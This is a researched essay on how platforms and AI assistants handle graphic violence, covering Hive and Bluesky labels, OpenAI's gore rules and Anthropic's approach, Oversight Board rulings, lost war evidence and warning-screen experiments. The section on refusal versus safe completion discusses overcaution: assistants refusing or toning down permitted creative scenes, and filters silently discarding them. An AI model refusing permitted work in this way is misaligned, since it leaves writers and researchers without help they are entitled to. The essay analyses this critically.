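Bluesky's graphic-media label depends mainly on what a picture shows. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky sends each posted image, or individual frames of a video, to Hive, which returns scores for 128 classes. Bluesky's own code compares some of these scores with fixed thresholds and applies the label if the image scores high enough for "very bloody", "human corpse" or "hanging".

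Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a guide to these classes, makes it possible to work out what the label should cover if the classifier performs as intended:

- A photograph of a gunshot wound gets the label.
- A photograph of a blood transfusion doesn't, because Hive has a separate class for blood in medical settings, and Bluesky's rule leaves that class out.
- An autopsy photograph gets the label, since it shows a corpse.
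- A photograph of somebody's grandmother in an open casket gets it for the same reason, even though nothing violent happened to her.
- A still from a television drama gets it if an actor is made up as a corpse.
- A cartoon corpse doesn't get it.
- A medieval woodcut of a hanging does, because Hive treats art and photographs alike in its "hanging" class. A woodcut of a beheading probably doesn't, because for corpses and blood Hive puts art in other classes.

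The rule on actors follows from relying on appearance, since a single frame doesn't show that an apparent corpse is a living actor. As a partial exception, Hive doesn't intend to flag deaths acted on stage as corpses, but it warns that convincing fake blood will probably trigger the classifier anyway.

Hive uses some kinds of context that are visible in the picture, such as a laboratory, a drawing style or a dialysis machine. A trainee surgeon on Bluesky who wants to see operations but not war casualties may therefore be better served than one would expect from the single setting for graphic media, though autopsy images are an exception. A photograph of a dead man usually doesn't show whether it comes from a newspaper, an archive or a gore collection, and Hive has no class for news or history among its violence classes.

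Bluesky isn't necessarily wrong to label a picture of an actor, because the label can simply mean that some viewers may not want to see it. Its guidelines welcome journalism "when appropriately labeled" and prohibit graphic content meant to shock, but exempt clearly fictional violence from that ban. However, a viewer who hides graphic media to avoid dead bodies from a real war will also hide stills from crime dramas.

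The difference between the two meanings can also affect research. Majumdar and colleagues had people annotate Bluesky posts, who counted fictional violence and journalism as safe. But the detailed rules the researchers gave to AI models came partly from Hive's guide and included corpses played by actors. A model that followed those rules could be marked wrong for labelling a film still.

### OpenAI's rule on gore for assistants

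Unlike a picture classifier, an assistant usually receives a request from somebody who may explain what the text is for. OpenAI sets out how its models should respond in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this document OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior."

The first version of OpenAI's rules for its assistant, from May 2024, prohibited it from serving gore. OpenAI was already considering "whether we can responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content" ("not safe for work") in age-appropriate contexts. *ChatGPT Bows To Pornographers In New OpenAI Update, Allowing "Erotica And Gore"*, a hostile article from Fandom Pulse, quotes both that statement and the rule as OpenAI rewrote it in February 2025. The new rule, which applied to text, pictures and audio, still prohibited generating extreme gore but made an exception for science, history,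 news, creative work and "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

OpenAI also allowed transformations, meaning work on sensitive material that the user supplies. Garattoni, in *OpenAI libera "modo adulto" do ChatGPT*, quotes a related passage that also lists medical and educational contexts. Together these provisions cover war reporters, novelists, historians and trainee surgeons. Both apply to a trainee surgeon summarising a clinical note, because the task is medical and a transformation.

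The rule has so many exceptions that it forbids rather little. Nearly any request for a story counts as creative. The rule mostly forbids extreme gore with no apparent purpose, or with a purpose that looks like a pretext, which is close to what "gratuitous" means. OpenAI's rule for assistants is therefore much more like YouTube's test of purpose than like OpenAI's own classifier labels.

The exception doesn't mention attitude, so a user who wants comic verse about a real casualty could call the request creative, and any objection to its cruelty would have to rest on another rule. Developers can't simply switch the rule off either. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists it among the platform rules, which were then the highest level of authority, above instructions from developers and users. However, the operator of a horror-writing app can provide the context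 that the exception requires by telling the model that the app's users write horror.

#### Users under 18

OpenAI treats a user's age as a separate kind of context. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* reserves a level of authority for rules that OpenAI may vary by product or by user characteristics such as age. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to its *Model Release Notes*, these principles tell the assistant to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay", among other things.

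That phrase restricts a form of conversation, regardless of how much detail it includes. A fifteen-year-old who asks what shell fragments did to soldiers' legs in 1916 is not asking for roleplay. If the same teenager asked the assistant to play a torturer, with the teenager as prisoner, the assistant would refuse even if the scene contained no blood. Read literally, the phrase could also rule out a fairly tame sword fight in a text adventure. OpenAI says in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it grounded the principles in developmental science.

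#### The October 2026 version

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and respecting people's ability to make their own choices. In its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company said that some default behaviours had changed but didn't mention gore. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The exception for creative, historical and other contexts has therefore probably survived in substance.

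The update added a section called "Consider context carefully". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it covers how the model should use memory and personalisation without disregarding privacy or the user's control. "Context" here mainly means what the model knows about the user. This can affect requests for gore, because an unexplained request to describe a compound fracture looks different if the user mentioned surgical training last week.

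A model can also infer too much from what a user has said before. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a court decision, and the model should still give an even-handed answer. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't assume that someone who wrote a horror story wants extra gore in a history summary a month later.

These documents describe how models are intended to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the guidelines.

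### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses a document it calls a constitution. CNA describes it as a written set of principles that guides how the model behaves and makes the values behind it more transparent. Mowshowitz says OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the gap.

On that description, whether Claude writes the scene in the ditch should depend less on whether "creative" appears in a list of exceptions and more on Claude's judgement of the request. This helps in cases that nobody thought to list, such as a bereaved sister who is neither a doctor nor a journalist but wants to understand an autopsy report. Under OpenAI's rule, she would have to fall under "other contexts". Relying on judgement also makes mistakes harder to prove, because a novelist refused by GPT can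 point to a word in the rule, while a refusal based on general judgement is harder to check against any particular sentence.

### Whether the choice is binary

A model asked for a violent scene has options besides writing it or refusing, although a filter around the model is roughly limited to allowing or blocking the text.

A filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. Each text falls on one side of the operator's threshold or the other, however finely graded the scores are. The filter never changes the text, so it can't remove a graphic detail from a paragraph and keep the rest.

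The model can write the scene in full, describe the medic's face instead of the wound, end the chapter before she looks down, or put a warning at the top. It can summarise a graphic document the user has pasted in. It can also ask how much detail the user wants, which may be the most useful response for a novelist.

OpenAI's training relied much more on refusal before the company adopted safe completions, a method that Yuan and colleagues described. It sets the reward for an answer by multiplying the answer's helpfulness and safety scores. Under the older approach, a model that mistook an acceptable request for a harmful one gave the user no answer. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to match the new method, saying that this should make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

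We can see how far this moves the model away from refusing by adding a polite refusal, with an assumed *h* of 0.1, to the earlier ditch example. The full scene had *h* = 0.9 and the toned-down scene had *h* = 0.6.

- The refusal is completely safe, so *s* = 1 and its reward is 0.1.
- If the toned-down scene is also completely safe, its reward is 0.6.
- The full scene earns 0.9 × *s*, which exceeds 0.6 only if *s* is above two-thirds.

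The refusal would win only if the safety grader scored the toned-down scene below one-sixth and the full scene below one-ninth. The grader would have to rate even the toned-down scene as unsafe, which could happen with a request for bomb-making instructions but should be rare for a scene in a novel.

Context enters this calculation through *s*. If the safety grader applies the Model Spec's exception for creative work, *s* should be close to 1 and training will favour the full scene. If the grader treats graphic detail as a fault in itself, as a careless reader of the "violence/graphic" label might, *s* may drop below two-thirds. Training would then favour the milder scene, and the novelist would get less graphic detail than the Model Spec allows.

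Safe completion hasn't replaced refusal everywhere. The October 2025 Model Spec refers to requests that require "refusal or safe completion", and tells the model to default to inaction when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. OpenAI still instructs the model to refuse when teenagers ask for violent roleplay.

A filter can also block the model's compromise, a toned-down scene. The scene still depicts an injury, so it fits OpenAI's wider "violence" label even if it doesn't fit "violence/graphic". An operator who blocks only the graphic label may let it through, but one who blocks both will probably stop it. Unless the operator explains what happened, the novelist can't tell whether the model refused or the filter discarded a finished scene.

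## Disputed removals and lost records of war

The most detailed public accounts of how a platform handles real footage of injury and death come from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but may decline them. Three of the rulings concern videos from Sudan, Nigeria and Gaza that Meta removed, although the people who posted them apparently wanted others to know what had happened.

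### The Sudan video

On 25 October 2021 Sudan's army seized power and shut down the internet. The next day a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. The Arabic caption urged people to stand together and not to trust the military, and some of its hashtags referred to documenting military abuses.

Meta's software flagged the video the same day. After a human moderator decided that it broke the rule on graphic violence, Meta removed it and blocked the user from posting for 30 days. The user objected, and specialists at the company granted a newsworthiness allowance on 29 October. But they sent the decision outside their usual tools, and the video didn't reappear until 2 December, by which time it was of little use as a warning to people nearby. Meta restored it behind a warning screen and only for adults.

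In *Sudan graphic video*, a June 2022 decision, the Oversight Board agreed that the post belonged on Facebook behind a warning screen. It also agreed that the original removal had followed the rule as written, and its main complaint was about the rule. As in today's standard, the preamble allowed for posts that raise awareness, but the rule itself contained no such exception. Meta's internal instructions to moderators didn't contain one either.

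A post that broke Meta's graphic violence standard could stay up only with a newsworthiness allowance, and Meta documented 17 of those for graphic violence in the year to March 2022. In the first three quarters of 2021, it removed 90.7 million pieces of content under the same standard. Meta's Oversight Board thought it unlikely that only 17 posts worldwide had deserved to stay up. The comparison doesn't give an error rate, because the periods differ and nobody knows how many of the removed posts documented abuses. If one in 100,000 did, that would be about 900 posts.

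There was also a serious objection to showing the video, because viewers could identify the victim. The Board accepted that the victim or the family might not have wanted the footage to circulate, but concluded that the warning screen protected their dignity well enough. That seems optimistic, since anyone who clicks through still sees the victim. The Board argued more convincingly that the public needed such footage. The army had taken over state media and cracked down on newspapers, so social media had become a crucial source of information about what soldiers were doing.

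The Board recommended that Meta amend its standard to allow such videos, behind a warning screen, when people share them to document or raise awareness of human rights abuses. It also asked Meta to develop criteria for recognising these videos.

### The church attack in Nigeria

On 5 June 2022 gunmen attacked a Catholic church in Owo, in southwestern Nigeria, and killed at least 40 people. Within hours an Instagram user posted a video of bloodied bodies on the church floor, some with their faces visible. Meta's software classified this first version as probably showing violent deaths and, as the rule required, left it up with a warning screen. Instagram didn't tell the user about the screen.

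Three days after the attack, Meta added a nearly identical video to a "bank" of known videos. Its software deletes matching posts without further review. Adding the video was a mistake because it showed no innards. While the software was still checking older posts for matches, the user added a caption that called the attack sad and ended with a long list of hashtags. Most were about airsoft, a game in which players shoot at each other with replica guns. The others were about gun collectors, military simulations and the sound of gunfire. Shortly afterwards, the software found the match and removed the post, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal.

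When the Board took the case, Meta admitted the mistake and deleted the other video from the bank. But it kept the user's post down, this time because of the hashtags. It took the gunfire hashtag as a joke about the massacre and thought the airsoft hashtags compared the attack to a game. Under its rule, Meta removes posts with sadistic remarks even if the user also wants to raise awareness.

In the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack*, a majority concluded that the user had shown no pleasure in anyone's suffering, and ordered Meta to restore the video behind a warning screen. Instagram users routinely add hashtags to reach people with the same hobby, and this user had put similar ones on many other posts. Research that the Board commissioned found that airsoft and gun enthusiasts use these hashtags widely. The comments included prayers for the victims, and the user had answered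 several of them sympathetically.

The minority argued that gun-game hashtags under a video of shooting victims would appear sadistic to survivors and relatives, whatever the user had meant by them, and that a warning screen would not make the post less traumatic. A screen lets people choose whether to see the bodies, but someone who clicks through to look for a brother still finds the airsoft hashtags. The minority also pointed out that a moderator or casual reader wouldn't know that the user put these hashtags on most posts.

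Both groups agreed that, hashtags aside, the video needed a warning screen. They disagreed about whether to judge a remark sadistic by the user's attitude or by its effect on the bereaved. I find it hard to dismiss either answer, but only the majority's requires research that a moderator has no time to do.

### Al-Shifa Hospital

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifier removed graphic content from the region. The change caught more videos that broke the rule but also made mistaken removals more likely.

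In the second week of November an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed children among the dead and injured, one of them apparently dead from a severe head wound. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, and no human looked at the video until the Board selected the case.

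Meta then found that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which would have broken the rule. It restored the post for adults behind a warning screen and stopped recommending it. It added that the video should have stayed up even with visible organs, because the user had shared it to raise awareness, although the text of the rule was less permissive.

In *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a fast-track decision from December 2023, the Oversight Board approved the warning screen but objected that the post was no longer recommended to users. It reasoned that a screen lets adults decide whether to look, but many never get that choice if a post isn't recommended. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports that the Board made the same objection in August 2026 about posts condemning sexual harassment.

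The Board also wanted reviewers to first ask whether someone had posted a video to raise awareness or condemn what it showed. Meta's process first checked whether organs were visible, and its software did not appear able to add a warning screen based on a video's caption.

### Meta's policy forum of June 2023

Meta had by then already considered the exception that the Board proposed after the Sudan case. On 6 June 2023 its policy forum compared two options for videos from "human rights abuse contexts":

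- **Remove by default.** Meta would keep its existing rule. It could still allow some of the prohibited videos behind a warning label, either one at a time or through broader allowances during a crisis.
- **Allow by default.** Meta would put a warning label on videos of dismemberment, innards and charred bodies if people shared them to raise awareness. Decapitation and throat-slitting would still need a newsworthiness allowance.

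The company had surveyed 23,400 adults in 13 countries. Seventy-nine per cent wanted Facebook to keep the human rights footage that people found most disturbing, such as an amputated hand or charred bodies. This included 59 per cent who wanted a warning label and 20 per cent who didn't. Four in five said allowing the footage would raise awareness of abuses.

Meta nevertheless recommended removal by default. The 119 people it had consulted outside the company did not agree on a general definition of a "human rights abuse context". The survey couldn't provide one, because respondents answered questions about footage that Meta had already described as showing human rights abuse. People can want Facebook to keep such footage without being able to identify it among unlabelled videos.

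Meta also lists adversarial behaviour and scale as key factors in its slides. The slides don't give the full argument, but it can easily be inferred from the example videos. One had no caption, and another had the caption "This is horrible, why are people doing this??" If a caption like that were enough to qualify for the exception, anyone who collects gore could type it. Requiring more would leave thousands of moderators to decide how much more a frightened witness should have written. Meta also mentions safety risks to the people in the footage and distress to viewers, and mistakenly allowing a video would expose both groups to harm.

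A weakness of this argument is that removal by default still requires someone to judge a post's purpose before granting an allowance. Meta just makes that judgment for very few posts, often after the events are no longer news. Under the other option, if a gore collector fooled the moderators, his video would stay up behind a warning label, which is roughly how Meta already treats his photographs.

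Meta later told the Board that it had "aligned on the status quo policy" and that specialists could still assess such videos when staff escalated them. The Board lists its recommendation as "reframed" by Meta.

### Reversals in 2026

In April 2026 the Oversight Board published a group of four cases from August and September 2025. In each case, Meta had removed a post and restored it after the Board asked about it. The Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) gives the users' explanations and Meta's reasons for restoring the posts.

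| Post | Purpose the user gave | Meta's reason for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Video of burn victims after a gas-truck explosion in Mexico City, with a warning not to pour water on them | To report the explosion | No redness, blistering, peeling or weeping fluid |
| Another video of burn victims, apparently from the same explosion | To inform the public | The picture darkens when the injuries come into focus |
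| Ukrainian news report on a soldier who crawled out of Russian captivity with his throat cut | To document torture | The wound appears in still images, which need only a warning screen and an age limit |
| Video of skin peeling from a hand, by a dermatology teacher | To educate students and health workers | Only surface flesh is visible, with no organs, bone or muscle |

Each of the four users had a plausible purpose, but Meta did not mention it in any of its reasons. The company judged the teacher's video by the depth of the wound, although its rule has a separate exception for medical settings. If the Ukrainian journalists had shown video of the soldier's throat, the same reasoning would have supported removal, even though the video might be better evidence of torture.

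Visual reasons do have a practical use, because Meta can more easily train a classifier to distinguish a blistered burn from an unblistered one than to recognise journalism. Meta's response to the Board, *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), describes all four removals as errors and promises no further updates. A better classifier might avoid these errors and still remove another teacher's video if it showed a little exposed muscle.

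Meta gave somewhat different reasons in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (1 September 2026). Two Instagram users had posted videos of severely injured and apparently dead people during Iran's crackdown on protesters. One was a journalist who said the footage came from a hospital in Tehran. The other wanted to help people find their relatives' bodies in the morgues of Mashhad. This time Meta did refer to the users' awareness-raising language. But it also said that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting, and it applied the screen and age limit it uses for medical footage. The setting alone could have led to the same result, so it isn't clear that the users' purpose made any difference.

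The Board stressed that posts like these are most valuable in the hours and days after an event. Restoring the Mashhad video months later doesn't help a family that was looking for a body in February. The Board also thought more advanced AI models might better recognise awareness-raising at scale, but wanted data and independent oversight before accepting that they did.

### Why the cases give no error rate

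These decisions don't show that Meta is usually wrong about graphic footage. According to gadgetblog.pp.ua's *Meta’s Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023*, the Board received 398,597 appeals that year, or about 7,500 for every decision. It doesn't choose cases at random. It took the Al-Shifa case because the case was urgent and resembled many other appeals from the region.

The cases from Mexico, Ukraine, Brazil and Iran are even less useful for estimating error rates. The Board decided them by a summary procedure that applies only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so all of them are errors by definition. The Board is good at finding out how particular errors happened, such as the wrongly banked video in Nigeria, and averaging the cases would hide those details.

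Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* tracks how much graphic content the company acts on, how much users appeal and how much it restores. As with TikTok's figures, restorations are an imperfect measure of mistakes, partly because Meta also restores posts when circumstances change. Appeals are also hard to interpret. Meta reported that the Israel-Hamas war led to more removals and other actions on graphic content, and more appeals, in the last quarter of 2023. But appeals would have risen with the volume of footage even if Meta's error rate had stayed the same.

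To estimate the error rate, researchers would need people with local knowledge to judge random samples of removed posts and of posts left up. They would also have to choose a standard, because the removal of the Sudan video was correct under the text of Meta's rule but wrong under its preamble.

### Footage that investigators could no longer find

In 2017 YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find extremist videos. That August, groups documenting the war in Syria discovered that YouTube had removed thousands of their videos and closed some of their channels. YouTube restored many of them after complaints. The groups' footage often showed the same fighters, weapons and bodies as the propaganda the software was meant to find.

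Some footage is both propaganda and evidence. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied partly on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. Someone who posts such a video to celebrate a killing does not qualify for an exception for raising awareness, but prosecutors may need the video even more. A platform can sensibly remove it from public view and keep a copy.

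For its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its own publications had cited as evidence and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11 per cent, had disappeared. The missing posts may include some that users deleted themselves or lost by closing their accounts, and some that broke reasonable rules, so the figure isn't a rate of wrongful removal. It also leaves out anything that software removed before an investigator saw it, which is hard to count because nobody outside the platform knows what was there.

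Archives have responded by copying footage before platforms remove it. The Syrian Archive, which collects and verifies footage of the war, grew into Mnemonic, which runs similar collections for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. Archivists typically save each file with its web address and date, and calculate a digital fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the file. In 2020 the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to collecting online evidence in a form that courts can use. But archives can only copy footage they find before platforms remove it, and automated removal gives them less time to find it.

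Only the platform has a copy of everything it removed. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it keeps rule-breaking content for one year. War crimes investigations often last much longer, so the Board asked for more durable and accessible storage of possible evidence. Meta has since briefed the Board on a new approach to retaining evidence of atrocities, but as of September 2026 Meta had not published the protocol. Without it, prosecutors and victims' lawyers have difficulty finding out what still exists and how to request it.

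### The Reels fault of February 2025

Platforms also sometimes show users graphic violence that they should have filtered out. In late February 2025, many Instagram users found their Reels, the app's feed of recommended short videos, full of killings, corpses and severe injuries. Some had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that caused the app to recommend videos it should not have.

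CNBC reporters saw several such videos with Instagram's "Sensitive Content" label. Meta had identified the content correctly, but its system then failed to keep the videos out of people's feeds, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

The incident also complicates the Board's objection in the Al-Shifa case. If Meta recommended graphic videos that raise awareness but not other graphic videos, it would need a reliable way to tell them apart. Otherwise some people would again see feeds like those in February, though with warning screens. Meta could reduce the risk by recommending such footage only to adults who already follow news from the conflict, but then it would not reach most of the people the uploader wanted to inform.

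### The footage of Charlie Kirk's killing

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot and killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk at a university event in Utah, in front of hundreds of people, many of them filming. *Social media trounces old media gatekeepers as news source* (Bauder, 2025) describes how most traditional news organisations left out the moment of the shooting. They showed Kirk tossing a hat to the crowd shortly before, and people fleeing afterwards. Online, millions watched the shooting from several angles and in slow motion. One person posted the clip on X with a message urging people to "stop the violence".

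The platforms chose different actions for much the same footage:

- Reddit removed the videos and prohibited people from uploading them again, according to Fox Business' *Social media giants scramble to control Charlie Kirk assassination videos*.
- YouTube removed some videos that lacked context and restricted others to signed-in adults.
- Meta put warning screens on the footage and limited it to adults, but told Fox News that it was removing posts that glorified the killing or the killer.
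- TikTok kept the footage out of its main feed, added warning screens and worked to remove close-ups, as the Daily Herald reported.

These choices roughly follow the written rules. Meta's standard puts a warning screen over violent deaths instead of removing them, so an adult who clicked through and saw the shooting on Facebook was seeing something the rules allowed. But the teenagers in Seminera and Gecker (2025), *Teens say they can’t escape graphic videos of Charlie Kirk shooting*, said they couldn't avoid the footage on TikTok, X and Instagram, although most of these platforms had promised to restrict it for people their age.

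A guest interviewed by Tech Policy Press criticised platforms for promising content warnings but applying them too slowly, and for automatically playing videos to people who weren't expecting them. Bauder describes a professor in New York whose teenage son texted her about the shooting after school. When she told him there were no reports that Kirk had died, he asked whether she had seen the video, because nobody could have survived that. He had apparently already watched it, so a later warning screen would not have helped him.

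### Two Australian rulings on "gratuitous" violence

Australia's Classification Board, which rates films, gave footage of the killing a "Refused Classification" rating the day after it happened. Nobody may legally host or share material with this rating, according to *Removal notices target illegal online material*, a statement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. X asked for a review of the rating on two clips, and in December 2025 a majority of the Classification Review Board changed it to R18+, which restricts them to adults.

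Under the Australian guidelines, a film is refused classification if its depiction of real violence has a high impact and is "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive". The first clip lasted five seconds and showed the shot, the blood and Kirk's collapse. In the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05226 (5”)* (2025), the majority accepted that the clip had a high impact but decided that the depiction was not gratuitous enough to ban "because of the lack of detail". The camera was some distance away, the picture was poor, and there were no close-ups or replays.

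That answer judges purpose largely by the amount of detail. The majority also considered purpose more directly, saying that the clip recorded a widely discussed event and had value for news reporting and debate about gun violence. The minority thought the clip was gratuitous because public commentary didn't require anyone to see a man bleed to death.

The second clip had more obvious, though conflicting, signs of its maker's purpose. Somebody had added a warning with crying emojis, a fake "Breaking News" banner, a username and a pop song called "Rescue". In *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05224 (19”)* (2025), the majority found that these additions did not increase the impact of the violence, and counted the missing sound of the event among the factors that limited detail. The minority considered the clip to be raw footage of a man's death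 that somebody had turned into a shareable video, probably for entertainment or to gain likes and views.

Both sides were looking at the same 19-second clip, and neither had evidence from the person who made it. The song could be a clumsy tribute or a way to attract viewers, and could easily be both.

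## Experiments on warning screens

Most people click through warning screens. In several experiments since 2020, about four in five Instagram users uncovered a single blurred picture. Psychologists have also found that warnings mostly don't make the picture easier to bear. Much of the evidence comes from one group at Flinders University in Australia, so the papers share many methods and weaknesses.

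### How many people look

Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, ran two studies. In the first, they asked Instagram users how likely they would be to uncover a blurred image in their feed, and about 80 per cent said they would uncover it. In the second, they showed each person one blurred image and let them uncover it or click "next photo". About 85 per cent uncovered it.

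On a real feed, a person can see many warning screens in a row. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) built a mock Instagram feed that mixed screened pictures with neutral and pleasant ones. *A nervous wait* (2023), by Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, gives more figures from the same project, covering 263 Americans who clicked through the feed for five minutes and saw about 20 screens each.

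| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Said they would uncover a blurred image | About 80% |
| Uncovered a single blurred image | About 85% |
| Uncovered the first screen in the mock feed | About 85% |
| Uncovered at least one picture in the mock feed | 94.7% |
| Uncovered every screened picture in the mock feed | 52.7% |
| Average share of screened pictures uncovered | 70.7% |

By the last measure, people left roughly six in every 20 pictures covered, and they would have seen all 20 without the screens. The researchers correctly conclude that screens don't deter most people, but covering a picture still prevents a fair number of viewings.

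The cover probably achieves this, and the warning printed on it adds little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, pooled earlier experiments on many kinds of warnings. According to *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that work, people in five studies viewed troubling material at about the same rate whether or not they were warned. Unlike a plain warning, a screen requires viewers to click before they see the material, and some people don't click.

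Participants in the mock feed also had more reason to look than ordinary users do, because the researchers had told them to expect questions about the pictures afterwards. Takarangi and colleagues excluded 34 people who said they had uncovered pictures because they thought the task required it. Others may have thought the same without saying so.

Victoria Bridgland, Ella Moeck and Melanie Takarangi asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to record in a diary for seven days whether they had seen trigger warnings on social media and whether they had looked at the material. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reported that nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning chose to view the content.

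The breakdown in Dolan (2025), *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, makes this figure less dramatic. Nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning that week, and those who did saw about four on average. Around 11 per cent of them always avoided the material, and more than a third always looked. The "nearly 90 per cent" is therefore probably everyone who looked at least once. Roughly half must have looked at some things and skipped others, as one would expect from people who use warnings to choose, though Dolan adds that most of them leaned heavily towards looking.

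People overestimate how much warnings will deter them. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* found that 48 per cent of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71 per cent thought it would lead others to do so.

### Looking in order to find out

More than half of the diary-keepers who looked gave curiosity as their main reason. In *Beyond the blur*, a doctoral thesis on Instagram's warning screens, Simister (2024) asked participants to rate possible reasons for uncovering a picture. They most strongly endorsed reasons related to seeking information, such as being eager to learn what the picture was.

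Around 2020, Instagram introduced the wording "may contain graphic or violent content" for its warning screens on photos. This could describe a dead soldier, an operation or an injured dog, so users have to uncover the photo to find out which it is. The label's lack of context is a nuisance for moderators, but it is also part of what attracts viewers.

Experiments outside social media suggest the same thing. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes one in which students could click buttons that sometimes had unpleasant results. Students who didn't know what most of the buttons would do clicked about 39, while students who knew what most would do clicked about 28. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

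If uncertainty makes people click, a screen that describes the picture should get fewer clicks. Simister tested this and found that participants uncovered pictures least often when the screen described the content, and most often when it had Instagram's usual vague wording. A description could still upset people, since it makes them think about what they have chosen not to see. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found no such effect for short descriptions, although detailed ones raised anxiety. In that paper's second experiment, participants saw a single screen, and most uncovered the picture whether or not the screen had a description. Descriptions seem to reduce how often people look, but looking remains common.

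Researchers don't fully agree about how much a warning should say. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concluded from two studies that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and outline the emotional reactions it may cause. Bridgland and her co-authors have criticised warnings for outlining these reactions without telling people how to cope with them. Both groups prefer a warning that names the content to one that only calls it sensitive.

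A classifier that produces only the label "graphic" can't write a description such as "surgeons reattach a man's hand", but the uploader often could. A platform could ask for a few words before publishing the picture. A gore collector might lie, but moderators would at least have a description to check.

### Viewers with depression or trauma

Warning screens are meant partly to help people with mental health problems avoid pictures that might make those problems worse. The experiments offer little evidence that people use them this way. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) reports that, in the first of the two Instagram studies, people with more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more likely to want to uncover a blurred image. In the mock feed, Simister and colleagues found that people uncovered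 pictures at similar rates whatever their vulnerabilities. The diary study also found no link between symptoms and avoidance.

All three projects measured vulnerability with questionnaires about symptoms or past trauma, and a general score may miss the people who would benefit. A woman who lost a son in a car crash might look at war photographs every day and never want to see another crash. If all the screens carry the same vague wording, she can't tell which ones to leave closed. Among the diary-keepers who avoided material, some named particular subjects, such as animal cruelty or death.

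*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* gives a similar account from interviews. Participants said blurring let people choose whether to look, but that a warning had to mention self-harm or suicide specifically to be effective. The screens in the experiments told people little, which may partly explain why they didn't avoid the pictures. A fairer test would match the pictures to what each viewer dreads, but it would be difficult to get ethics approval for it.

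### Anxiety before the picture and distress after it

A screen could still help someone who clicks through by giving them a moment to prepare. Takarangi and colleagues tested this in three steps, measuring anxiety and negative mood before and after each task.

The 263 people who browsed the mock feed became more anxious over the five minutes. Those who uncovered every picture were no more anxious than the rest, although the proportion of pictures people uncovered was weakly correlated with their anxiety (0.14). Since nearly everyone saw both warning screens and unpleasant pictures, the study couldn't separate their effects.

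The second study used screens alone, and participants could not uncover the pictures. The researchers showed 203 people 20 neutral pictures, 20 pleasant ones and 20 covered ones, for five seconds each. Half saw Instagram-style warning screens over the covered pictures, and the other half saw plain grey rectangles. Anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations in the group with warnings, a small to medium effect, and by only 0.02 in the group with grey rectangles. The warnings still had more effect when the researchers compared only people who believed that both kinds of cover hid something unpleasant.

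The warned group ended up only "somewhat" anxious on average. The effect may also fade as people get used to the screens, since anxiety rose slightly less among participants who had seen them on their own Instagram feeds.

In the third study, all 220 participants saw the unpleasant pictures. Half saw a warning screen for five seconds before each picture, while the others saw geometric shapes scattered through the sequence so that the task took equally long. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups and by a similar amount. The anxiety data were about six times as likely if the screens made no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested. For negative mood, the ratio was only about two to one, so a small effect on mood remains possible.

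Other experiments have had mostly similar results. The Association for Psychological Science reports that, across the nine relevant studies in the meta-analysis, warnings didn't change how much distress, fear or anxiety people felt after seeing the material.

Takarangi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison. All participants had read a consent form warning that they might see graphic images, so even the unwarned group had received one warning. The third study therefore shows only that 20 more warnings don't help people who already know what kind of pictures to expect. It doesn't test what happens when someone scrolling through recipes comes across a picture of a corpse, which researchers can hardly recreate with volunteers who have given informed consent.

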